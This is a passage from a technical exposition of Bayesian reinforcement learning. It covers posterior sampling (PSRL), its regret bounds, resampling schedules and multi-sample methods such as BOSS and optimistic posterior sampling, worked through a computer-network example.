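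The alternative samplers search over orderings of the variables instead of over graphs. *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026) still walks over graphs and reports that it inherits the mixing problems that ordering methods were designed to overcome. In parent graphs, time already orders the variables, so the exact tables of parent sets are the natural way to avoid these problems.

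When a walk is unavoidable, the basic check is to run two or more from different starting graphs on the same data and compare the probabilities they assign to each link. *Bayesian structure learning and sampling of Bayesian networks* (2021) plots one run's link probabilities against the other's. Points along the diagonal are a good sign, and scattered points mean the answer depends on the start. For the ten-machine network, one chain could start with no links and another with all 45. Plotting a single link over time is much less informative, and *The Traceplot Thickens* (2024) found such a plot almost useless for a network of 15 variables. A plot of distances between whole graphs, measured by the number of links that differ, immediately showed that some chains stood still for long stretches and that one was exploring a different region from the rest. Five machines have only $2^{10}=1{,}024$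 symmetric graphs, so a designer can score every one and test the sampler against the exact posterior before trusting it on ten.

These checks cannot detect a prior that excludes the true model. The sampling chains can all agree, and the posterior can be narrow, around a wrong model. Asmuth and colleagues showed this by modifying the chain problem so that actions slip with probability 0.2 in three states and 0.7 in the other two. The Tied prior allows only one slip probability. With equal visits to all five states, its posterior concentrates near 0.4, which is wrong for every state, with a standard deviation of about 0.016 after 1,000 observations. This lowered the agent's rewards. The clustering prior could represent both groups of states and did better than either Tied or Full.

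Splitting the data along lines the model ignores can reveal a wrong model class. Counting slips separately for each state would show the rates of 0.2 and 0.7 within a few dozen visits. For the network, every factored model makes the questionable assumption that machines fail independently given the current state. Under that assumption, two running machines with no failed neighbours should fail in the same step about once in 900 steps, or once or twice in 1,500 steps. An operator who counts twenty such coincidences has found the effect of the shared power supply, and has to add a variable for it or let one machine's next value depend on the other's.

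## Sampling one model and following its best policy

An agent with a posterior over models still needs a rule for choosing actions. Planning over belief states would give the best rule but takes far too much computation, and acting on the expected model can leave a promising action untried forever. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) is a compromise that takes little computation. The agent draws one model from its posterior, follows the best policy for that model, and after a while draws again.

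Thompson proposed the idea in 1933 for choosing between two options with unknown success rates, so methods that draw a new sample before every action are called Thompson sampling. Strens applied it to MDPs in 2000 as a heuristic called "Bayesian Dynamic Programming". Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, renamed the method PSRL and proved a bound on how much reward it loses while learning.

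### The procedure

Suppose the operator of the computer network works in episodes of $H$ steps. Before each episode, the agent does the following:

1. Pick one of its stored wirings at random, with probability equal to the wiring's weight.
2. For every row of that wiring's tables, draw a failure probability from the row's Dirichlet distribution.
3. Solve the resulting MDP as though the drawn probabilities were the true ones.
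4. Follow the solution for $H$ steps and record every transition.
5. Update the weights and counts, and start again.

For a row with counts (30, 2), one draw of the second outcome's probability might be 2% and the next 11%. With counts of (291, 11), nearly all draws lie between 1.5% and 6%. The sampled policies therefore vary a lot at first and less as data arrive, with no exploration rate to set.

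The agent chooses each policy with exactly the posterior probability that it is the best one, so it never chooses a policy that the data have ruled out but sometimes tries one that has only a small chance of being best. Because it keeps to one model for a whole episode, it can carry out a plan whose reward comes only after many steps. An agent that explores by taking random actions can't do this reliably. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the example of a river with $S$ positions in a row, where the only reward is at the far end and an episode allows just enough steps to get there. Until such an agent has seen the reward, it chooses left or right at random, and with 20 positions it reaches the far end in fewer than one in 500,000 episodes.

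Step 3 is the main computation. For ten machines in a flat table, one sweep of the Bellman equation takes 1,024 × 11 × 1,024 multiplications, or about 11.5 million. Twenty sweeps solve an episode of twenty steps, which is easy for an ordinary computer. With thirty machines, there are about a billion joint states, and the agent can still draw a model but can no longer solve it exactly.

### Regret, averaged over the prior or in the worst case

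Regret is the reward that an agent loses compared with one that knew the true model from the start. Let $V_M(\mu)$ be the expected reward of policy $\mu$ over one episode if $M$ is the true model. Let $M^*$ be the actual environment, $\mu^*$ its best policy, and $\mu_k$ the policy that the agent follows in episode $k$. Then

$$\Delta_k=V_{M^*}(\mu^*)-V_{M^*}(\mu_k),\qquad \text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k,$$

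where $T$ counts time steps and $K=T/H$ counts episodes. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per step goes to zero.

Regret depends on the true environment, and Bayesian regret is its expected value when that environment is drawn from the agent's prior. A worst-case regret bound holds for every environment in some class, however unlikely under the prior. Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that a worst-case bound implies the same bound on Bayesian regret for any prior on that class, but the converse does not hold in general.

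Bayesian regret can be much smaller than the regret in a particular environment. Suppose each episode is a single choice between a safe action with reward 0.55 and a new action whose reward is either always 1 or always 0. The agent's prior gives "always 1" a probability of one in a thousand. PSRL then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing the new action in each episode until it tries it once and learns the reward. If the reward is 0, the total regret is 0.55. If it is 1, the agent first takes the safe action for an average of 999 episodes, and its expected regret is about 450. Averaged over the prior, the regret is 0.999 × 0.55 + 0.001 × 450, or about 1. With a small enough prior probability, the regret when the new action's reward is 1 can be arbitrarily large.

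An optimistic agent would do much better in that unlucky world. It acts on the most favourable model that the data have not ruled out, so it would try the new action in the first episode and lose at most 0.55.

### Why a single sample works

The proof that Osband and colleagues gave has four steps, and later proofs keep most of them.

It starts from the fact that, given everything the agent has seen, the true model and the sampled model have the same distribution. The posterior describes what the true model could be, and the sample is a draw from that same posterior. So for any function $g$ that the history fixes,

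$$\mathbb{E}[g(M^*)\mid\text{history}]=\mathbb{E}[g(M_k)\mid\text{history}].$$

This is the posterior sampling lemma. It requires the prior to be the distribution that the environment really came from.

The lemma makes it possible to replace regret with something easier to analyse. Regret involves $\mu^*$, which the agent never learns for certain. But $V_{M^*}(\mu^*)$ is the best achievable value in the true model and $V_{M_k}(\mu_k)$ is the best achievable value in the sampled model, so the two have the same expectation. Swapping one for the other gives

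$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k]=\mathbb{E}\big[V_{M_k}(\mu_k)-V_{M^*}(\mu_k)\big].$$

The right-hand side compares one policy, the one that the agent actually follows, in two models. The choice between the safe and the new action shows how this works if the prior gives "pays 1" and "pays 0" equal probability, which makes the four combinations below equally likely:

| New action really pays | Sampled model | Agent chooses | Regret | Value in sample minus real value |
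|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pays 1 | new | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | pays 0 | safe | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0 | pays 1 | new | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0 | pays 0 | safe | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last two columns differ in individual rows and match only on average, so the argument proves a bound on Bayesian regret that does not carry over to any one environment.

In the third step, the gap between the two models breaks up into errors about single transitions. Take one machine that nobody reboots, which earns 1 per step while it runs, over an episode of three steps. Its true failure probability is 1/30, and the sampled model has 1/100. The sampled model values the episode at 2.970 and the real value is 2.901, a gap of 0.069. At the first step, the sampled model overstates the chance of survival by 0.0233, and it values a surviving machine at 1.99, which contributes 0.046. At the second step, the same error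 of 0.0233 applies to a machine worth 1 that is still running with probability 29/30, which contributes 0.023. The two contributions add up to the whole gap. In general, with known rewards,

$$V_{M_k}(\mu_k)-V_{M^*}(\mu_k)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s'}\big(P_k(s'\mid s_h,a_h)-P^*(s'\mid s_h,a_h)\big)V_{k,h+1}(s')\Big],$$

where $P_k$ and $P^*$ are the sampled and true next-state probabilities, $V_{k,h+1}$ is the value of the rest of the episode in the sampled model, and the expectation follows the states that the agent really visits. Errors in rows that the agent doesn't visit cost nothing.

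Finally, these errors shrink with data. After $N$ visits to a state-action pair, both the true and the sampled row lie, with high probability, within a distance of order $\sqrt{S/N}$ of the observed frequencies, where $S$ now stands for the number of states. The lemma extends this bound to the sampled row because the region around the frequencies depends only on the history, so the two models fall outside it equally often. With rewards between 0 and 1, the rest of an episode is worth at most $H$, so each visit adds at most about $H\sqrt{S/N}$ to the regret. Summing $1/\sqrt N$ over $n$ visits to one pair gives about $2\sqrt n$. The total over all pairs is largest when the agent spreads its $T$ steps evenly over the $SA$ pairs, where $A$ is the number of actions, and is then about $2\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying by $H\sqrt S$ gives a Bayesian regret of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

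### The simulations, and why the first bound was so loose

This bound holds for any prior, but it is much larger than the regret seen in practice. With the constants in Osband and colleagues' appendix, it is $HS\sqrt{30\,AT\ln(SAT)}$. For a problem with six states, two actions and episodes of twenty steps, the formula gives about 318,000 after 10,000 steps, although no agent can lose more than 10,000 in that time. The bound first drops below the maximum possible loss after about 16 million steps.

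Osband and colleagues tested PSRL on just such a problem, RiverSwim. Swimming left always succeeds and earns a small reward at the near end. Swimming right often fails, but a much larger reward waits at the far end. They also generated random MDPs with ten states and five actions. The opponent was UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010, whose guarantee takes the same form once it is adapted to episodes. Each figure is the total regret over 10,000 steps in 20 simulations:

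| Problem | PSRL | UCRL2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs, episodes of 20 steps | 10,400 | 59,200 | 5.7 |
| Random MDPs, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 | 15 |
| RiverSwim, episodes of 20 steps | 69 | 1,260 | 18 |
| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 | 34 |

The random MDPs were drawn from the same prior that PSRL used, which favours PSRL. RiverSwim was not, so it is the fairer test, and PSRL's advantage was larger there. This is probably due in part to the prior's starting count of 1/6 for each next state. With counts this small, the sampled transition distribution for an untried action puts most of its probability on one or two randomly chosen states. Sometimes one of these is the far end of the river, and the agent then heads for it throughout the episode.

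Osband and Van Roy traced UCRL2's poor results to the shape of its confidence regions. UCRL2 bounds each row separately and assumes the best case in all of them at once, which is far more favourable than anything plausible given the data. In one of their examples, a single action leads at random to one of $2N$ states, half of which give a reward of 1 and half 0, so the start is worth 1/2. With $N=10$ and 1,000 episodes seen, the radius used in the 2013 proof is about 2.3. Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 in this measure, so the region excludes nothing, and an optimistic agent could still value the start at 1. With starting counts of 1, a value drawn from the posterior has a mean close to 1/2 and a standard deviation of 0.016.

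PSRL's proof uses regions of the same kind, but the algorithm does not. A loose region weakens PSRL's regret bound without changing its behaviour, whereas it makes UCRL2 explore unnecessarily. Osband and Van Roy proved a general result for optimistic algorithms whose analysis follows the standard pattern of building a region, acting on its best case and bounding the error. PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most twice the bound for any such algorithm, plus 2. This holds even if the optimistic algorithm would take too long to run.

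UCRL2 is an old baseline, though, and optimistic algorithms have since improved. UCBVI, described in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, adds a bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions and reaches the best possible worst-case rate. Recent comparisons are closer. In *OPSRL-SSP*, Xu, Wei and Chen (2026) studied tasks in which the agent must reach a goal at the lowest cost. Their variant of posterior sampling performed about as well as plain posterior sampling and the best optimistic algorithms.

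### Tighter bounds under weaker assumptions

Papers on PSRL count time differently, and this makes their bounds hard to compare. Some use $T$ for time steps and others use it for episodes. It also matters whether the dynamics are the same at every step of an episode, as in the computer network, or may differ from step to step. In the second case there are $H$ times as many rows to learn, and the best possible rate is worse by a factor of $\sqrt H$. With $T=HK$ throughout and logarithmic factors left out, the results for Bayesian regret are:

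| Result | Prior | Dynamics | In time steps | In episodes | Gap to the best possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues, 2013 | any | same at every step | $HS\sqrt{AT}$ | $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$ | $\sqrt{SH}$ |
| Osband and Van Roy, 2017 | independent Dirichlet rows | same at every step | $H\sqrt{SAT}$ | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | $\sqrt H$ |
| Goo and Hong, 2026 | any | may differ by step | $H\sqrt{SAT}$ | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | none |
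| Goo and Hong, 2026 | any | same at every step | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ | $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$ | none |

The 2017 result, which circulated in 2016, replaced $S$ by $\sqrt S$ in the regret bound, a factor of 32 for ten machines in a flat table. Its proof requires an independent Dirichlet prior for each row, so it doesn't cover tied parameters or priors over unknown wirings, where one failure is evidence about many rows. Osband and Van Roy conjectured that the true rate for unchanging dynamics was $\sqrt{HSAT}$. Goo and Hong list an information-theoretic bound from 2023 that gets close to the best rate, but only after a start-up period whose length depends on the prior.

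Goo and Hong's paper of September 2026 settles the conjecture in the leading term, for any joint prior over rewards and transitions. The proof is hard because the sampled rows and the values that the agent computes from them depend on each other. If a sampled row gives too much probability to some state, the same sample may also overvalue that state, and the two errors reinforce each other. Earlier proofs handled this by bounding a row's error for every possible set of values at once, which introduces the extra $\sqrt S$.

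Goo and Hong avoid most of that cost by comparing both models with the observed frequencies $\hat p$. Write $V_k$ for the optimal values in the sampled model and $V^*$ for those in the true model. Then the error at each visited row splits into

$$(P_k-P^*)V_k=(P_k-\hat p)V_k+(\hat p-P^*)V^*+(\hat p-P^*)(V_k-V^*).$$

The first two terms pair each model with its own values. For any fixed model those values are also fixed, so standard concentration inequalities bound the terms without the extra $\sqrt S$, and the posterior sampling lemma extends the bound to the sampled model. Only the last term needs a bound that holds for every possible set of values, which brings in the $\sqrt S$. That term contains the difference between the two sets of values, which is small whenever the model errors and the regret are small. The $\sqrt S$ therefore appears only in a term that grows at most logarithmically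 with $K$.

For unchanging dynamics, that remaining term is of order $SAH(S+H)$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term exceeds it only once $K$ passes $SA(S+H)^2$, which is about 8,000 episodes for RiverSwim with twenty-step episodes and about 12 billion for ten machines in a flat table. The theorem therefore establishes the rate for long runs, but its bound is not useful to an operator with 1,500 steps of data and an unstructured model. Bounds for factored models replace the number of joint states with much smaller quantities.

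The theorem also assumes that the agent draws exactly from its posterior and solves the sampled model exactly. An agent that keeps ten wirings and refreshes them with a short random walk only approximates both steps. Goo and Hong leave approximate sampling and planning to future work.

### Worst-case regret and wrong priors

The theorem holds for any prior, provided the environment is drawn from the same prior the agent uses, so it is not a worst-case guarantee. In the example with the safe and the new action, it holds whether the prior probability is one in a thousand or one in a million, even as the regret in the unlucky world grows without limit.

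A worst-case guarantee would instead bound PSRL's regret in every MDP for a fixed, reasonable prior, such as Dirichlet counts of 1 in every row. Such results exist for bandits, which have only one state. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* gives a bound of order $\sqrt{AT\ln T}$ for Thompson sampling with counts of (1, 1). For plain PSRL in MDPs with many states, proving a bound that matches the best possible rate still appears to be an open problem as of late 2026. *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (2022) listed a high-probability bound for the single-sample method as an open question, and Goo and Hong's result covers only Bayesian regret. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) also leaves the worst case open for continuous states.

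In a fixed environment, the optimal values of the true and the sampled model no longer cancel on average. The sampled models may repeatedly undervalue the best policy, so that the agent avoids it and collects no data that could correct the mistake. *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (2025) explains that the bandit proof only needs the samples to be optimistic with some constant probability. In an MDP, a good route may pass through twenty uncertain rows. If a proof requires a favourable draw in every row, and each has an even chance, that happens about once in a million draws. Methods that draw several samples for each row and use the most favourable one avoid this problem and have worst-case guarantees at the best possible rate.

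The effect of a wrong prior depends on how wrong it is. Bayesian regret is an average over the prior, so if the prior gives a family of environments a probability $p$ above zero, the average regret within that family is at most the Bayesian regret divided by $p$. Osband and colleagues used this to show that PSRL's regret grows no faster than about $\sqrt T$ in any such family. But the uniform prior over wirings gives each wiring a probability of one in 35 trillion, so the bound for the true wiring is 35 trillion times the Bayesian regret. This bound may be very pessimistic, because it does not take into account that the data can single out the true wiring within a few hundred steps.

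If the prior rules out the true model, no guarantee holds. An agent that is certain the new action gives a reward of 0 never tries it, so it loses 0.45 in every episode. With the Tied prior, an agent in the modified chain problem draws a slip rate near 0.4 in every episode and plans with it, however much data it collects.

Starting counts can also hurt learning even when they rule nothing out. With the complete-parent model's tiny counts, once a machine has survived a single step in some row, a sampled failure probability for that row exceeds 1% only about once in 450 draws. PSRL explores only as much as its samples vary, so an overconfident prior almost eliminates exploration. This matters less in the computer network, which needs little deliberate exploration. Osband and colleagues ran RiverSwim with an intentionally misspecified prior and found that PSRL still learned quickly, so moderate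 errors in the prior do not necessarily prevent fast learning.

### How long to keep a sampled model

An agent that works in episodes can sample a new model at the start of each one. The network runs continuously, so the designer has to choose a schedule for resampling.

Sampling a new model at every step lets the agent always use its latest data, but it can also make the agent wander. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014) gives an example in which an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with $x$ steps to either end. The agent knows everything except which end holds the reward, and it considers both equally likely. Nothing it sees before reaching an end changes its beliefs, so if it samples a new model at every step, each sample is equally likely to send it left or right. The agent therefore takes a random walk and needs $x^2$ steps on average to reach an end, or 100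 steps for a distance of 10. An agent that keeps its first sample reaches an end in 10 steps.

Keeping the draw solves this problem but not every problem. In a variation, the agent starts one step away from the left end, with the right end far away. The sensible plan is to check the left end first, because this costs almost nothing. An agent that draws one model and commits to it sets off for the far end half the time. The table gives the expected discounted reward with a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1:

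| Corridor | Best possible | One draw, kept until the agent reaches an end | New draw at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 states, start in the middle | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 21 states, start beside the left end | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 101 states, start beside the left end | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

As the corridor gets longer, committing earns only half of what is possible. Drawing a new model at every step does better here, because an agent that wanders while next to the left end will probably reach it soon. Which schedule is better depends on whether the problem rewards persistence or quick changes of plan.

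This is consistent with the regret bounds, because the agent makes the mistake only once before learning where the reward is, and a single loss adds little to regret over a long run. Discounting gives early losses more weight, and Guez and colleagues stress that the guarantees for PSRL concern a different objective.

The first schedules for tasks without resets depended on what the agent had seen. Osband and colleagues borrowed UCRL2's rule, which starts a new episode when the number of visits to any state-action pair has doubled. In 2017, Ouyang and colleagues added a second trigger, which ends a sample once it has lasted one step longer than the one before. Rules that count visits work badly when there are many states, because the first visit to a new pair triggers the doubling rule. A flat table for ten machines has 11,264 pairs, so an operator would draw a new model at a large share of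 the early steps.

In *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*, Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022) resample at random times instead. At every step the agent draws a new model with probability $1-\gamma$ and otherwise keeps the old one. It follows a policy that is optimal for the sampled model under discount factor $\gamma$. The current model is still in use $t$ steps later with probability $\gamma^t$, which is also the weight that discounting gives a reward at that step. With the network's discount factor of 0.95, a sample would last 20 steps on average. In the corridor with ten steps to either end, such an agent would reach an end without turning round about 80% of the time.

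Here the discount factor $\gamma$ is a setting of the algorithm, and performance is measured by the long-run average reward per step. With a fixed $\gamma$, the loss per step never falls to zero, so the agent has to plan further ahead as the run gets longer. Xu, Dong and Van Roy set $\gamma=1-\sqrt{SA/T}$ and prove a Bayesian regret of order $\tau S\sqrt{AT}$, where $\tau$ measures how long a policy takes for its average reward to get close to its long-run value. For RiverSwim over 100,000 steps, this means drawing a new model about every 91 steps on average. For ten machines in a flat table, the formula gives a valid probability only if the run is longer than 11,264 steps. In 50 simulated runs of RiverSwim without resets, the random schedule did about as well as Ouyang and colleagues' rule and far better than a schedule that doubles the time between draws.

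Under any schedule, an agent that follows the best policy for one sampled model ignores how useful new information will be, which is a more basic weakness. Suppose an action gives a reward of either 1 every time or −10 every time, with equal probability, and the alternative gives 0. Trying the action once loses 4.5 on average and gains an average of 1/2 on each later occasion when the agent can use the answer, so the trial is worthwhile only if the choice will come up more than nine more times. PSRL tries the action with probability 1/2 even if the choice will never recur. Having more options makes this worse. Guez and colleagues consider tasks with three untested options, each of which has a 2/5 chance of being good. A sampled model then contains at least one option that looks good 78% of the time, and the agent takes it even when skipping the task would be better.

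One experiment used records of 8,124 mushrooms, of which 51.8% are edible. At each step the agent sees a mushroom's colour, smell and other features, and either eats it or moves on. The reward is 5 for eating an edible mushroom and −15 for eating a poisonous one, so eating every mushroom loses 4.64 per mushroom on average. With a discount factor of 0.97 and no initial data, an agent that planned ahead over its beliefs earned a positive return, and Thompson sampling with the same statistical model earned less. Thompson sampling did worse when it kept each sample for 33 steps than when it drew a new one at every step, because it was slower to react to a bad mushroom.

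## Sampling several models and combining them

An agent that draws one model from its posterior tries an unfamiliar action only when the action looks best in that model. If the posterior gives an untried action a 5% chance of being best, PSRL, which follows one sampled model for a whole episode, tries it in about one episode in twenty. An agent that draws five models and tries whatever looks best in any of them would try it 23% of the time, and one that draws 59 models would try it 95% of the time. Drawing several models thus increases exploration, but it takes more computation and can lead the agent to try actions that aren't worth trying.

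Asmuth and colleagues argued that any method based on sampling must specify when to sample, how many models to draw and how to combine them. They first published their approach, an algorithm called BOSS ("best of sampled set"), in 2009.

### Merging the models

BOSS has two settings, the number of models $K$ and a visit count $B$. The agent does the following:

1. Draw $K$ complete transition models from the posterior.
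2. Merge them into one MDP with the same states but $K$ times as many actions. Each new action combines a real action with one of the $K$ models and leads to next states with that model's probabilities.
3. Solve the merged MDP. Where its best choice is "action $a$ under model 3", take action $a$.
4. Update the posterior after every step, but keep the policy until some state-action pair reaches its $B$th visit. Then return to step 1.

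Merging makes the agent more optimistic than any of its models. Suppose the agent has to get through two doors to earn a reward of 1, with one attempt at each. One sampled model gives it success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and another gives 0.3 and 0.8. The route is worth 0.18 under the first model and 0.24 under the second. In the merged MDP, the agent can use the 0.9 at the first door and the 0.8 at the second, so the route is worth 0.72.

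The same effect applies to a running machine with counts of 30 for "stays up" and 2 for "fails". Its true failure probability is 3.3%, and a single draw is typically about 5%. The agent plans with the lowest of its $K$ draws, which is typically about 2% for $K=5$ and about 0.5% for $K=59$.

Each sweep of the Bellman equation takes $K$ times as long as with one model. For ten machines in a flat table and $K=5$, a sweep takes about 58 million multiplications. But the agent doesn't replan often, because each state-action pair can reach its $B$th visit only once. On the five-state chain, which has ten pairs, the agent makes at most ten plans after the first. After the last plan, its policy never changes, however much data arrives.

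### Why the merged model is probably optimistic

BOSS relies on the merged MDP valuing each state at least as highly as the true MDP does. When this holds, if the agent earns about as much as the merged model predicts, its policy is close to optimal. If it earns much less, the model is wrong about some state-action pair that the agent is likely to visit, and visiting that pair improves the posterior. The agent can visit pairs with fewer than $B$ observations at most $SAB$ times, so its reward can't keep falling short of the prediction forever.

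The number of models needed for optimism at one fixed state follows from a short argument. Let $P$ be the probability that a model drawn from the posterior values the state at least as highly as the true model does, and let $\delta$ be the acceptable chance of failure. If $P$ is at least $\delta/2$, all $K$ draws fall short with probability at most $(1-\delta/2)^K$. If $P$ is smaller, the true model must be among the most favourable models in the posterior. This is itself unlikely, because the true model is distributed like a draw from the posterior and lands in the top $\delta/2$ with probability at most $\delta/2$. Setting $(1-\delta/2)^K=\delta/2$ makes the two chances add up to $\delta$, which gives

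$$K=\frac{\ln(\delta/2)}{\ln(1-\delta/2)}.$$

For a failure chance of 10%, this is $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.95=58.4$, so the agent needs 59 models. Asmuth and colleagues used five in most of their experiments, and with five the formula guarantees only that the failure chance is at most 49%.

The formula is looser than necessary. Given the data, the true model and the $K$ sampled models are $K+1$ independent draws from the same distribution, so the true model is strictly the best of them with probability at most $1/(K+1)$. Nine models therefore limit the chance of failure to 10%, and five limit it to about 17%.

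A guarantee for the whole run must hold for every state at every replanning, so the acceptable failure chance for each case is the overall chance divided by $S^2A$. On the chain, 10% overall leaves 0.2% for each case, and the formula then requires about 6,900 models. For ten machines in a flat table, it requires 4.4 billion. Adding up failure chances is very conservative, and the calculation also leaves out the extra optimism from merging. Still, the values of $K$ that people use are far too small for the proof to cover.

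With $K$ and $B$ large enough, the theorem states that, with probability at least $1-4\delta$, the agent's expected discounted reward is within $4\epsilon$ of the best possible at all but

$$O\!\left(\frac{SAB}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac1\delta\,\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

steps. $B$ has to be large enough for the sampled rows to lie within $\epsilon(1-\gamma)^2$ of the true ones. Take a discount factor of 0.95, rewards between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon=1$, which is 5% of the largest possible value of 20. The rows then have to be accurate to 0.0025, and estimating the chain's slip probability that precisely takes roughly 100,000 visits per pair. The experiments used $B=10$. The theorem also assumes that the environment comes from the agent's prior. It shows that the number of bad steps grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but it is no help in choosing the settings.

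The experimental evidence for drawing more than one model comes from the modified chain problem with two slip probabilities. Rewards generally rose with $K$, the number of models sampled, and the difference between $K=1$ and $K=10$ was statistically significant (p < 0.001). BOSS with $K=1$ is almost the same as Strens's method, so the experiment compares the two methods fairly directly. But it is one small problem in which a wrong action never loses much reward. On the original chain with a flat-table prior, Strens's method, which samples one model, scored slightly higher than BOSS with $K=5$.

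### Letting the posterior set the number of draws

BOSS draws as many models for a pair that the agent has tried a thousand times as for one it has never tried. In 2010, Castro and Precup, in *Smarter Sampling in Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a separate number for each pair:

$$K(s,a)=\max_{s'}\left\lceil\frac{\sigma^2_{s,a}(s')}{\epsilon}\right\rceil$$

Here $\sigma^2_{s,a}(s')$ is the posterior variance of the probability of moving to $s'$, and $\epsilon$ is now a threshold that the designer chooses. The brackets round up. For the running machine, a threshold of 0.01 gives:

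| Counts (stays up, fails) | Posterior variance | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.083 | 9 |
| (3, 1) | 0.038 | 4 |
| (3, 2) | 0.040 | 4 |
| (30, 2) | 0.002 | 1 |

Castro and Precup also replaced the visit count $B$ with a threshold on how much the model has changed. After each step, their agent takes the row it has just updated, divides the change in each expected probability since the last sampling by the standard deviation at that sampling, and adds up the results. If the total exceeds the threshold, the agent samples again. For a machine with counts (30, 2), one more step without a failure gives a total of 0.09, and a failure gives 1.35. With a threshold of 1, which Castro and Precup used in two of their mazes, only the failure would make the agent sample and plan again.

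They compared this method, which later authors call SBOSS, with BOSS on the chain and on mazes with 36, 56 and 240 states. SBOSS earned more reward in less computing time. In the two smaller mazes, BOSS appeared to get stuck on a "safe" policy that earned little.

This advantage seems to come from deciding well when to sample, since the number of draws can't explain it. For the mazes, Castro and Precup selected thresholds $\epsilon$ between 0.1 and 0.5. Their starting counts add up to 1 in each row, so the posterior variance of a probability never exceeds 1/12, and the formula gives exactly one draw for every pair. In the mazes, then, a single draw did better than BOSS with five or seven. They also tested a version that used their formula but kept BOSS's fixed visit count, and it got stuck in the same two mazes even though it too drew only one sample per pair.

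This evidence is limited because Castro and Precup averaged only ten runs and tuned each algorithm on the same problems they reported. In *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Castronovo, Ernst and colleagues (2016) criticised tests of SBOSS and similar methods for using a few hand-picked MDPs, because the choice of MDPs can change how the algorithms rank. They recommended testing on many MDPs drawn at random from a distribution.

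### A gamble that extra samples make worse

Optimism is useful when a disappointing trial costs little. Guez and colleagues constructed a one-step problem in which it does harm. One action always gives 0. The other gives a negative reward $c$ with probability $p$ and a reward of 1 otherwise. A sampled model shows either the loss or the gain, and BOSS gambles if even one of its $K$ models shows the gain. Its expected reward is

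$$(1-p^K)\,\big(p\,c+1-p\big).$$

The first factor is the probability of gambling, and the second is the average result of a gamble. With $p=0.5$ and $c=-5$, the average result is −2:

| Agent | Probability of gambling | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never gambles | 0 | 0 |
| One sample | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| BOSS, $K=2$ | 0.75 | −1.50 |
| BOSS, $K=5$ | 0.97 | −1.94 |
| BOSS, $K=10$ | 0.999 | −2.00 |

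Guez and colleagues then link these gambles so that the agent faces a new, independent one in each of $n$ states before returning to the start. With 100 states and a discount factor of 0.95, the expected discounted reward is about −20 with one sample and about −38 with $K=5$. This is consistent with the BOSS theorem, which allows many bad steps, and the bad steps here all come early.

Whether gambling is a mistake depends on how soon the agent can use what it learns. A trial loses 2 on average, and half the time it reveals an action that gives 1 on every later visit. If the agent returns to the same gamble every $n$ steps, the trial pays for itself only when

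$$\frac12\cdot\frac{0.95^n}{1-0.95^n}>2,$$

which holds for $n$ up to 4. For a gamble that recurs at every step, trying it is worth 7.5 on balance, and an agent with $K=5$ is right to be eager. The trouble is that BOSS gambles with probability 0.97 in both cases, because neither $K$ nor the merging takes account of how often the information will be useful.

The visit count $B$ can increase the loss, because the agent replans only when some state-action pair reaches its $B$th visit. With $B=10$, an agent that keeps facing the same losing gamble could take it ten times before replanning, and lose 50 instead of 5.

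### Worst-case guarantees with fewer samples

Like the PSRL proof, the argument for BOSS treats the true model as a draw from the posterior, so it gives no worst-case guarantee. To get one, researchers had to show that the posterior is spread widely enough for some draws to be optimistic whatever the true model is.

Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, did this by deliberately widening the posterior. They divide all counts by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the run length. Dividing (30, 2) by 4, for instance, gives (7.5, 0.5), which has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.081 instead of 0.042. For each pair, the agent draws a number of rows roughly proportional to the number of states $S$. It merges them as in BOSS and keeps the resulting policy until the visits to some pair have doubled. Pairs with few visits follow a different rule,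 which moves some probability from the observed next states to one state picked at random. For ten machines in a flat table, this rule applies until a pair has had more than 12 million visits, so the agent would hardly ever sample from the posterior.

Agrawal and Jia's 2017 paper stated a regret bound of order $D\sqrt{SAT}$, where $D$, the diameter, is the expected number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. This would have improved on the optimistic algorithm UCRL2 by a factor of $\sqrt S$, but the proof used a false lemma, which bounded the summed distance between observed frequencies and true probabilities independently of the number of states. Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, showed that for equally likely states the distance grows like $\sqrt S$. Under the lemma, with 1,024 equally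 likely next states and 10,000 observations, the distance would exceed 0.024 at most 5% of the time, but the typical distance is about 0.25. Agrawal and Jia (2023), in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, withdraw the 2017 bound and give the corrected one as $DS\sqrt{AT}$, the same rate as UCRL2.

Agrawal and Jia had also asked whether far fewer draws would do and whether the dependence on $S$ could be improved. *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (2022) answered yes to both for tasks with episodes of fixed length $H$. Its algorithm, OPSRL, works as follows:

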